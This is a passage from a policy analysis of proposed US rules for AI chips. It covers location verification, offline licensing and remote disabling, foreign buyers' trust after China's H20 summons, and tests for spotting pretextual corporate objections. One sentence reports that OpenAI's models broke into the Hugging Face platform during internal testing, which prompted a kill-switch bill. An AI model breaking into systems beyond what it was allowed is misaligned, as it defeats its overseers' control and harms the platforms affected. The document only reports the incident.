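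If the account is right, remote disabling can make stolen equipment much less useful, even to an army. The case is weaker evidence for disabling chips against their owners' wishes, because this lock helped the dealer the troops had stolen the machines from. The thieves were also reportedly looking for help to bypass the lock, and they could still have sold the machines for parts.

The second case involves ASML, a Dutch company whose machines are used to make advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Its unnamed sources said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML declined to comment. The case shows that governments value such a power, but no public record shows anyone using it, so whether it would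 work in a war is unproven. The machines also need frequent maintenance from ASML, so their owners would depend on the company even without a shut-off command. ASML has sold only a few hundred of these machines, while a licensing system for AI chips might cover millions of devices.

The CrowdStrike outage is a better guide to what could go wrong at that scale. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many could not stay running long enough to download a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

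CrowdStrike's software had no kill switch, and nobody intended to stop the computers. The outage therefore shows how far an accident can spread through any central update system, including one for location checks or ordinary security patches. Licensing adds another risk, because an error in the code that checks licences could make chips reject valid ones. The 15-day reserve in the earlier example would not help, because the chips would be rejecting licences that had not expired. The obvious precaution is to send each update to a small group of machines first, which CrowdStrike promised to do after the outage.

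### Coercion of allies and political targeting

The United States might one day be in a trade dispute with an ally whose hospitals and banks run on American chips. Washington could already refuse to sell the ally more chips, but those in its data centres would keep running. With offline licensing, Washington could also disable the existing chips by letting their licences lapse. Hinting that it might not renew them could be enough, and would leave little public evidence.

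A government could also target a single organization, because each licence names a particular chip. Aarne and Petrie concede that licences from a national government would give it "substantially more power over individual users" and that it could abuse this power. They consider geofencing less open to abuse, because whoever runs the landmark server that checks a chip's location can single out a place but not an individual chip. But large companies often have data centres to themselves, so switching off the local server could still disable one company's chips alone.

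Proponents reply that governments can already do most of this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out that a state could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and order those companies to monitor and control their customers. They would also put the mechanisms only in data-centre chips, which limits their use against ordinary political activity. The reply is largely convincing for a government's power over companies in its own territory, but less so for a foreign government's power. The US government has no easy way to switch off a data centre in France today, but it would have one if the chips there needed a licence that only it could issue.

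Aarne and Petrie add that a state is unlikely to adopt flexHEGs unless it sees AI as being as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that a state with this belief would impose some oversight anyway. This may explain why a government would build the system, but it does not limit how later officials could use it. For example, they could use it in a tariff dispute, even if it was designed to prevent a catastrophe.

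### From location to workloads to disabling

Location verification could expand into monitoring what chips compute, and then into disabling them. The likelihood of this function creep depends on the steps each extension would need.

| Extension | Technical step | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| Using location records for purposes other than finding smuggled chips | None | A change in BIS's practice, unless a statute forbids it |
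| Monitoring workloads | New software with access to what the chip is doing | A new requirement from BIS |
| Making chips depend on a licence | A firmware update that the chipmaker signs and the owner installs | A new requirement or a condition on export licences |
| Stopping a lawful customer's chips | None, once chips depend on a licence | A decision not to renew |

Checking workloads as well as location would expand what the system can do, because the signed random number used to verify location reveals nothing about the customer's work. O'Grady's essay for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, notes that the original bill's study would have covered workload checks. Even under the narrower later drafts, officials who wanted to monitor workloads could probably justify it on anti-smuggling grounds, since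 knowing what a chip computes would help to show who was really using it.

Making chips depend on a licence is the most important step, and it may require only modest technical work. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Petrie also judged the task probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put in some products in 2021, because the chip would not have to recognize different kinds of work. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the most important security features the design needs.

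This finding weakens one form of the slippery-slope argument. If existing chips could accept a licensing update, blocking location checks would not rule out remote disabling. The main barriers would be getting the chipmaker to write and sign the update and getting owners to install it. Petrie suggests that a government could compel owners to install it, or favour those who do when they next buy chips.

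The political form of the argument is stronger. Officials could use a registry that matches chips to owners to identify whose licence to refuse. A location requirement would also accustom chipmakers and BIS to using firmware for enforcement. CNAS writes that once the government has mandated the security features, officials need not use them immediately and could respond quickly to new threats. CNAS sees this flexibility as an advantage, but a critic would worry that Congress might approve a dormant feature and leave the decision about using it to future officials.

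Recent events give each side some support. Congress has moved away from disabling in later drafts of the Chip Security Act, but the executive branch has extended export controls from chip sales to chip rentals. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports a temporary agency rule, announced in November 2026, that limits foreign countries' access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The purpose still seems to be to keep computing power from certain countries, so the rule is good evidence that controls spread to close loopholes, but weaker evidence that officials use them for unrelated purposes.

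The slide towards abuse is easiest once chips depend on licences, because the issuer can then stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, without new engineering or a new law. With only a location requirement, at least one more visible step would be needed before anyone could stop a chip, and opponents would have a chance to resist it.

### Whether legal or technical limits would hold

A statute could make that step harder. A ban on kill switches would restrain a Secretary of Commerce more than the clause in the June 2026 amendment, which does not forbid kill switches. Congress could also limit what BIS may use location records for. If lawmakers ever approved licensing, they could require notice and a court's approval before a refusal took effect, and make the licence period long enough for the court to act.

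A later Congress could repeal any of these limits, but repeal is slow and public, so customers would have some warning. Foreign customers have more reason to worry about exceptions for emergencies and national security, because courts tend to defer to the government in such cases.

Hardware limits are harder to reverse, and researchers have proposed several:

- **Fixed keys.** Petrie's 2025 design builds the authorizer's public key into the circuit, so nobody can later hand control to a different authority. Nobody can take it away from an authority that abuses it, either.
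- **A guaranteed minimum.** A flexHEG chip could always fall back on a basic set of rules that permits small-scale computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions. It would also offer little to a company that needs thousands of chips working together.
- **A ratchet.** Owners could be free to refuse any update, so that in practice rules could only become looser. This would block function creep almost completely, but it would also let owners refuse security fixes, and it would prevent new restrictions in response to a newly discovered danger.

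All three limits depend on who can change the chip's design and firmware. If a single American company signs the firmware, the US government could order it to release a version without the ratchet or the guaranteed minimum, although owners with a right of refusal could decline to install it. The company could also leave the protections out of its next generation of chips. Hardware limits would be most reliable if they required signatures from parties in several countries and outsiders could inspect the design. An American export control is unlikely to require foreign signatures, because it is meant to leave decisions to the US government.

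The surest technical limit on abuse is to leave remote disabling out of the chip. A chip that signs a random number and has no licence check cannot stop when a licence expires. Aarne and Petrie similarly write that agreements based only on verification would give governments no additional directly restrictive power. Their argument supports treating location verification and remote disabling as separate decisions, with separate laws, even though both could be added through a firmware update.

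### Who advocates remote disabling

The main supporters of the Chip Security Act do not ask for remote disabling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and replies that it does not want them either. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, urged a "Yes" vote on the March version of the bill. It counts as a merit the bill's clause to ensure that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

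The advocates are mostly researchers, and they differ in how soon they would use the power. CNAS made the most concrete recommendation in January 2024, that the White House set up a working group, led by NIST, to get on-chip mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips. It suggested starting with firmware that tied an early form of operating licence to the export licence, for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion. In December, CNAS (2024) acknowledged that hardware mechanisms include "both desirable and undesirable possibilities", and gave the security module in iPhones as an example of a desirable one.

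Petrie argues for building the off-switch but leaves others to decide who should have authority over it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is more cautious and presents offline licensing as an option for future scenarios. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) favours licences that chips check locally, with chips slowing down or shutting off completely when a licence expires. It also notes that chips already in circulation, including those that cannot support attestation, would stay in use for a long transition period.

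The closest proposal in Congress concerns AI models rather than chips. Lawmakers from both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). The developer could argue with the department, or defy the order and risk the fines, whereas a chip whose licence had expired would stop even if its owner had a good case for keeping it running.

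## Whether foreign customers would lose trust in American chips

Foreign customers might buy fewer American chips even if nobody ever hacked or misused a built-in control, because they feared that someone would. Chipmakers and their trade groups predict that some would switch to Huawei or another rival, and that the United States would lose both the sales and its leverage over countries whose data centres run on American technology. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, warned in August 2025 that hidden controls would undermine global trust in US technology.

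For this to happen, buyers would have to dislike the control enough to accept a worse chip or a longer wait. The best-known evidence that they might do so comes from China.

### The H20 summons

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for that market. In mid-July the Trump administration said Nvidia could resume sales. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20.

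Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The statement refers to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and to American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". It does not describe any particular flaw in the H20. According to CTV News, Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

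Washington started granting H20 licences in August, but Nvidia told investors a year later that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that it could not sell its inventory. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought the H20 could bring in as much as $5 billion in one quarter if geopolitical issues receded. Nvidia had also shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 27 July, but this was more likely because of the American licence requirement than the summons, which came later.

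Beijing also restricted sales of the H200, a more powerful chip that the Trump administration agreed in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy. The US began issuing licences in February 2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

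### Why the Chinese case is weak evidence about a mandate

No American law required location verification when China's regulator summoned Nvidia, and none does now, so Chinese purchases cannot show how customers would react to a mandate. They may reflect the Chinese government's reaction to a proposal, but it also had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20.

The Chinese government wants companies to depend less on American technology and to buy more Chinese chips. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference, which means running the finished models. The policy seems designed to allow purchases of what Chinese industry cannot yet replace. It could also have a security motive, since a fear of remote shutdown might lead officials to prefer domestic chips for services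 that must keep running. American officials had also annoyed people in China. Geopolitechs notes that scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after two cabinet members publicly described it as far from advanced and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China.

Beijing had also acted against an American chip company on security grounds before the Chip Security Act was introduced. In March 2023 the same regulator opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, a memory chip maker, and seven weeks later announced that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of the firm.

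Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $840,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, which are less powerful and allowed under American rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). If these companies believe that Washington can monitor or disable Nvidia's products, they have ordered them anyway.

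Nvidia, by contrast, tells investors that draft bills can hurt its business even if they never become law, and that Beijing's questions after the American proposals had the effect of "discouraging customers from purchasing our products". This is plausible, since the regulator cited those proposals. They gave Beijing a public reason for something it may have wanted to do anyway, and a mandate would give it a stronger one. In 2025 Nvidia could deny the accusation, but under a mandate it might have to explain why a chip that responds to a location server is still not under anyone's remote control.

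Lost sales in China are an odd measure of the harm, because the export controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips. The Act's supporters would therefore not count every lost Chinese sale as harm. Buyers in other countries matter more to the argument, because the US government wants them to keep using American technology.

### Buyers outside China

Public evidence about these buyers is thinner, and much of it comes from the seller. Nvidia says export licensing encourages customers in China, the Middle East and other regions to look at suppliers in China, Europe and Israel. It names no customer and gives no figure for lost orders. A company also has to warn investors about risks that may never materialize, so the statement is better evidence of Nvidia's worries than of its customers' actions.

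Gulf buyers have accepted strict terms to get American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Two years earlier, G42's chief executive had said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. These companies evidently valued the chips more than freedom from American oversight. But they negotiated directly with Washington and had their governments' support, and an ordinary cloud company might be less willing to accept such terms.

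Malaysia has helped enforce the American controls by requiring a permit, since July 2025, to export or tranship American AI chips. But Huawei is a real alternative there. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. The announcement came before any American mandate, so customers can want a second supplier even without a mandate.

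Distrust also limits the alternatives to American chips. In 2020 India required bidders from countries that share a land border with it to register and pass security checks before they could win public contracts, a rule aimed mainly at China. A buyer who rejects American chips for fear of foreign control may find Huawei no safer. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls.

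The best support for the industry's prediction comes from Europe. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for scoring cloud suppliers on their independence from foreign control, including control of their supply chains. Public buyers who use it could mark down a supplier whose chips report to an American server. Yet even Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud in Munich, which the company presents as sovereign, uses about 10,000 processors from the American company Nvidia.

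Total sales give little sign of a wider loss of trust. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, although the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for eighteen months. American customers account for much of this revenue, so there could be losses abroad that don't show in the total. Demand also exceeds supply for many of Nvidia's products, so if a buyer in Jakarta cancels an order, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone in Texas. Its revenue would not fall, but the United States would lose some influence in Indonesia.

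### The forecasts after the Snowden disclosures

The American technology industry has predicted a collapse of foreign trust before. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked documents showing that the agency collected foreigners' data from American internet companies. Two months later Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies could lose about $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. For the lower figure he assumed that they would eventually lose 10% of the foreign market to European and Asian competitors, and for the higher one 20%. James Staten of the research firm Forrester counted a wider range of services and customers, and estimated that losses could reach $180 billion.

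Some foreign customers left American technology companies after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. Germany's interior ministry announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the telephone company Verizon. Cisco is a closer parallel to a chipmaker because it makes network equipment. It reported in November 2013 that orders from China had fallen by 18%, and one of its executives said the disclosures were making customers rethink decisions. But Cisco's orders fell further in Brazil and Russia, so weak economies were probably part of the cause.

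The American cloud companies kept growing. Annual revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. European providers should have gained most from distrust, but their share of their home market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. In 2015 Castro's think tank said the losses to the whole technology industry would probably far exceed $35 billion, though it gave no new total. Growth does not prove the forecasts wrong, because the American companies might have grown faster without the disclosures. But a lasting shift to European suppliers on the scale Castro had assumed should have been visible in those suppliers' market share.

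Distrust of American technology companies changed laws and the way companies operated more than it drove customers away. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the agreement that let companies send personal data to the United States, citing American surveillance. Cloud companies built more data centres in Europe and encrypted more of their traffic. They kept most of their customers, partly by spending money to reassure them.

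For AI chips, the comparison suggests smaller losses than the industry fears. The NSA secretly collected the contents of people's messages, whereas a location check would be public and reveal much less. Customers in 2013 could also choose among many local hosting companies, while in November 2026 Chinese chips still could not match some capabilities of the H200, which was not even Nvidia's newest chip. But the owner of a chip cannot easily remove a control from its firmware, whereas a cloud customer can encrypt its files or move them elsewhere. The gap with Chinese chips may also narrow. Transformer mentions reported plans to triple Chinese production of AI chips in 2026.

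### Whether verification would permit more exports

Six companies that support the Act wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 that stronger checks would increase American sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They reason that officials hesitate to approve exports to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia because the chips might go on to China. Officials could approve more and larger orders, on this view, if buyers could prove that the chips had not been moved.

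The signatories would profit from a mandate. They include GeoComply, which sells location checks to streaming and gambling companies and in February had co-written a paper supporting the bill. Their forecast deserves about as much scepticism as the chipmakers' forecast of lost trust.

A government that could see where chips were would have less need for broad export restrictions. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of policy proposals, points out that a blanket ban works only if it also covers every country suspected of helping smugglers. A ban that wide pushes buyers towards foreign suppliers and gives them a reason to design out American parts. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 shows how wide export controls can become. It would have required licences worldwide and put most countries in a restricted middle tier, but the Trump administration announced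 in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The approvals for G42 and Humain give this argument some support, since the US government allowed large sales to companies that accepted security and reporting conditions. But politics and investment deals also influenced those decisions, and the conditions did not depend on a ping-based check in every chip. The argument also depends on BIS using the new information to approve more licences. If BIS added location checks but continued to refuse or delay the same orders, customers would bear an extra burden without any benefit.

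The possible gains and losses apply to different sales, so a small loss of trust could outweigh a large improvement in approvals. Suppose American companies sell $100 billion of chips a year to the countries that a mandate covers, and BIS refuses or delays another $20 billion of orders because of the risk of diversion. If distrust cost the companies 3% of their existing sales, or $3 billion, verification would have to get 15% of the blocked or delayed orders approved to make up for the loss. These figures are invented, and each side would need to estimate the real ones.

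### Distrust of location checks and distrust of export controls

A foreign buyer can distrust American chips for several reasons, and dropping the location mandate would remove only some of them.

| Source of distrust | What the buyer fears | Would dropping a location mandate remove the fear? |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A record of where its chips are, in American hands | Yes, for the most part |
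| Remote disabling | Washington stopping its chips | Only the fear that location checks will lead to disabling |
| Export licensing | Refusal of the next order, or new conditions on its use | No |
| Covert tracking of shipments | Surveillance without its knowledge | No |

Nvidia attributes its losses mainly to licensing. It tells investors that the mere possibility of further export controls has reduced demand and helped competitors whose products are less likely to face restrictions. BNN Bloomberg reports that Jensen Huang blames American restrictions for reducing Nvidia's share of China's data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. These statements are evidence against the export controls much more than against a check that helps enforce them. Verification could remove more distrust than it created if it let BIS relax its licensing.

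Covert enforcement also reduces trust. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. In *US tracking device claims under lens*, an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, Ma (2025) cites experts who say such practices undermine trust in American products. China Daily has an interest in this conclusion, but a customer could reasonably object more to a hidden tracker than to a check described in a published rule. Open location verification might reduce the need for hidden trackers.

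### Warranted distrust and distrust spread by warnings

Customers' distrust is warranted if they would still feel it after reading an accurate description of the control. Buyers have good reason to worry that hackers might steal a register of chip locations, but they are mistaken if they think a timed signature would let Washington read their data. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes the point about data in defending the bill, which would have companies detect and report diversion without handing over customers' data. Fear of a later move to remote disabling is harder to dismiss. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that some policy experts expect a tracking requirement to lead to more intrusive controls, and describing today's check accurately cannot rule that out.

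Mistaken fears can still hurt sales, and chipmakers may help to spread them. If the leading seller of AI chips discusses location checks together with backdoors and kill switches, a foreign official might reasonably conclude that they are much the same. Nvidia does this in one passage of its report to investors, where it warns that rules on "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms" could introduce vulnerabilities and reduce demand. Throttling a chip means slowing it down, which a location check does not do.

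The chipmakers did not cause the H20 episode in this way, though. Reber published his post several days after the summons, and the Chinese regulator had cited lawmakers and experts who said the technology existed, not companies that called it dangerous. Proponents who describe remote shutdown as easy to add can alarm foreign customers as much as Nvidia can. Surveys could help measure how each side's language affects buyers. If data-centre buyers objected to a "tracking mandate" but accepted the same check after reading exactly what it sends, better information could restore much of the lost trust. If they still objected, the industry's prediction would look more plausible.

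### Data that would decide the matter

If the Secretary of Commerce varied the requirements by region and company, researchers could compare two groups of similar foreign buyers, one that had to use ping-based checks and one whose suppliers could comply with audits or written statements. If the American share of the first group's chip orders fell by, say, five percentage points more than the second's, distrust of the feature would be the likely cause, since changes in export licensing would affect both groups if BIS treated them alike. But BIS would probably require pings for buyers it already considered risky, so researchers would also need to compare the two groups' purchases before the rule.

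Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in late November 2026 it would make some foreign cloud companies use its location tool. Those companies' next orders may provide an earlier test of customers' trust, if Nvidia publishes them separately.

While chips are scarce, cancelled orders, lost tenders and Huawei's sales outside China would be better evidence of lost trust than revenue alone, especially if buyers gave their reasons. The clearest evidence would be procurement rules that exclude chips with mandatory location checks, because they would show that buyers object to the feature itself. Higher prices for untracked chips could mislead, since smugglers would also pay extra for them.

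To test the claim about new exports, BIS would need to publish figures from before and after verification began, showing how many licences it approved for countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, how many chips those licences covered, and how long each decision took. The comparison would have to cover several years, because companies plan data centres long in advance and build software around the chips they already own. A customer who lost trust in 2027 might not be able to change supplier until it bought its next generation of machines.

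## How to tell a sincere objection from a rationalization

Until researchers have figures like these, lawmakers must rely partly on what chipmakers say about their customers and their hardware. Chipmakers have money at stake, so they might object to a mandate whether or not their objections were good. An objection from such a company raises three separate questions:

- Is the argument sound?
- Does the company believe it?
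- Does it explain what the company does?

Suppose a chipmaker tells Congress that a bill requiring location checks would give hackers a way into its chips. Its engineers have found a real flaw, and its executives believe them. But the executives had already decided to fight the bill because they feared losing customers, and would have fought it even if the engineers had found nothing. The security argument is sound and the company believes it, but it is not why the company opposes the bill. Another company might oppose the same bill only because of a danger that turns out not to exist.

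A speaker can be sincere without disclosing every reason. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, counts a speaker as sincere if she believes what she intends to say. He imagines a judge who thinks either of two legal reasons is enough to decide a case. The judge prefers one, but his colleagues reject it, so he writes an opinion that gives only the other. The judge is sincere, although he has left out a reason he believes. A chipmaker that objects on security grounds without mentioning sales is also sincere if it believes the security risk is enough reason to reject the bill.

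### When a speaker's interest matters

Rejecting a claim because of its source, without examining the evidence for it, is the genetic fallacy. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) mentions the chemist who saw the structure of benzene in a dream. The dream was not evidence, but that didn't matter once chemists could defend the structure on other grounds. Likewise, someone who would profit from the bill's defeat is still right that a data centre with no internet connection cannot answer a ping. *What is "Rationalization"?* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) notes that someone can be rationalizing even when their justification is sound.

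An objector's interest in the outcome matters more when outsiders cannot check the claim. If a chipmaker says its private tests found that hackers could get through a location check into the rest of the chip, most readers have only the company's word for it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of an ice-cream manufacturers' group whose study finds that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader would be justified in looking hard for flaws in the study and in accepting fairly weak evidence of one. The chipmaker's claim is harder to judge, because the company with the most to lose may also know the most about the chip. The company can reduce the need for trust by publishing enough detail for independent engineers to repeat its tests.

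### Lies, pretexts and motivated reasoning

A liar tries to deceive by saying something he believes is false, but a speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. Newey, a political philosopher, describes a script that Britain's Ministry of Defence gave its press officers in 2003. If reporters asked whether the prime minister's office had been involved in an announcement, the officers were to reply that the ministry had made the decision to issue it. Reporters would infer that the prime minister's office had played no part, which was untrue. Newey judges such statements by what a reasonable and fully informed observer would think the speaker was inviting the audience to believe. By that test, a company could mislead people about location checks by answering every question about them with true statements about kill switches.

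A pretext is a reason a speaker gives to hide the real one. The stated reason may be true, and the speaker may even believe it, but it misleads others about why the speaker acted.

Motivated reasoning requires no intention to deceive. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed experiments on how people's wishes affect their conclusions. In one, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had something to lose if the claim was true, found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious.

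Kunda also found limits to this bias. People believe what they want to only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. In another caffeine experiment, readers with a reason to reject a study rated its methods as weaker than other readers did, but still recognized which parts were strong. If company engineers reason in the same way, they are more likely to exaggerate a real security risk than to convince themselves of one without any evidence. In other experiments Kunda describes, people reasoned more carefully if they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgement to others. Telling people afterwards did not help. A chipmaker's security assessment should therefore be more reliable if the engineers know from the start that outsiders will review it.

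In ordinary use, a rationalization is a justification for a position that someone holds for other reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis use the word more narrowly. In their sense, self-interest, or something else that is not good evidence for a conclusion, leads a person to favour it and then biases their search for a justification. The person must at least half believe the result, so a deliberate lie does not count. The ordinary sense is more useful for assessing companies, because outsiders can rarely tell what executives believe.

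Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) compare rationalization to crime because both need a motive and an opportunity. A company has plenty of opportunity when it makes forecasts, because nobody can yet prove how many foreign customers a mandate would drive away. It can choose a high estimate without obviously contradicting the evidence.

Many cases involve mixed motives. A company may care about both security and sales, and either might be enough to make it oppose a bill. Its reasons can also change. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe people who start with a biased opinion, then find good grounds for it and come to hold it for those reasons. A chipmaker might begin lobbying to protect its sales, discover a serious flaw in the bill while preparing its case, and from then on oppose the bill because of that flaw.

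### What sincerity means for a company

"The company believes this" could mean that the person who signed the statement believes it, that the executives who set the policy believe it, or that the company acts on the stated reason when it makes decisions. For example, a security chief can write an honest essay against a mandate that the finance department decided to oppose for its own reasons.

Outsiders can observe a company's actions more easily than its staff's beliefs. Chrisman (2022), in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, distinguishes expressive sincerity from discursive integrity and argues that people who want better political debate should not ignore discursive integrity. A company with such integrity would plausibly make consistent statements to different audiences and act on them. An objection can then count as sincere if the stated reason guides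 the company's position, even if the company has other reasons.

*Science journalism and epistemic virtues in science communication* disputes the philosopher Stephen John's arguments that sincerity is not necessarily a virtue when an institution speaks as an expert.

### Self-interest and principle on the same side

Companies often share a position with people who have no money at stake. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account of this in 1983, after working in government on proposed regulations and being surprised that industry representatives sometimes wanted to keep costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition.

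Yandle's theory is about support for regulation, but it extends easily to opposition. A chipmaker worried about sales and a researcher worried about hackers might both oppose a location mandate, while a company that sells location checks might join anti-smuggling campaigners in supporting one. The bootleggers' profits do not show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol, but they may explain why the Baptists' argument gets so much publicity. *Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, which applies the theory to another economist's government career, finds that the moral arguments that succeed can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A company might therefore change its public argument when the government changes, even if its interests stay the same.

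Some philosophers think that people who argue for or against laws should give only reasons they believe. Schwartzman defends this duty for judges because they use state power and owe an explanation to the people they use it on. He considers Martin Golding's objection that a judge's sincerity is irrelevant to whether a decision is justified, because that depends on how good the reasoning is. Schwartzman accepts that an insincere judge might give a good reason, but replies that judges are more likely to give good reasons if they believe them, and that the public cannot examine a judge's real grounds if they are hidden.

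Enrico Zoffoli treats sincerity as desirable in public argument but not required. One difficult case is a speaker who appeals to a belief only the audience holds, such as an atheist who offers a religious person a religious reason to support a law. A chipmaker that cared only about revenue might similarly tell senators that a mandate would weaken American influence. If the evidence for that claim is public, the senators can assess it without knowing the company's motives.

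In *Motive Matters*, Neblo (2014) argues that political debate needs more scrutiny of motives. Reasonable people can disagree on most issues, so someone with a bad motive can nearly always find a respectable argument. His example is a farmer who opposes many federal programmes, saying that the government should not manage the economy, but defends the ethanol subsidies he receives as protecting the environment. Each position is defensible alone, and the pattern looks suspicious only when the two are compared.

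Golding's point holds for arguments that lawmakers can check themselves. Schwartzman's reply is stronger for claims about unpublished firmware or private conversations with customers. A chipmaker does not have a judge's power or duties, but lawmakers who rely on its claims still need to know whether those claims are its real reasons for objecting.

### The citizenship question on the census

The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how outsiders can judge an organization's stated reasons without knowing what anyone privately thought. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects voters from racial discrimination.

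The government's internal records told a different story:

- The Secretary began work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing showed that he was then thinking about the Voting Rights Act.
- His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale".
- Commerce officials tried two other parts of the government before the Justice Department's civil rights staff agreed to ask for the data.
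- Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter in which the Justice Department made the request.
- The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The Court said that officials may take office with policies in mind and look for support for them, and that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones. But it said the only reason given here "seems to have been contrived", and it sent the decision back to the department. It did not hold that asking about citizenship was unlawful, so showing that the reason was contrived did not settle whether the policy was a good one.

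Justice Clarence Thomas dissented from this part of the ruling, writing that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that political opponents can easily make accusations of pretext. This danger is greater in a debate about a company, because critics usually have only the company's public statements, while the Court had more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

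### Six tests

The census case and the research on rationalization suggest six tests that outsiders can apply to a company. The failures in the table are hypothetical, and each could have an innocent explanation.

| Test | Example of a failure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the objection address the actual proposal? | The company attacks kill switches when the bill requires only location checks | It is responding to an earlier draft, or expects later rules to go further |
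| Does the company apply it to like cases? | It calls new firmware for regulators dangerous but adds similar firmware for its own purposes | Customers can refuse the company's version, or gain more from it |
| Does the company name a design it would accept? | It rejects every version and suggests no changes | Its principle rules out every version, or it fears that lawmakers will treat its suggestion as a minimum |
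| Do its private and public statements agree? | It tells Congress that a check is impossible and tells an official in private that it is easy | The two statements concern different designs or deadlines |
| Has it kept to the principle at a cost? | It accepts a feature it had called unsafe when a large customer asks for it | Refusing would have ruined the company, or it has fixed the problem |
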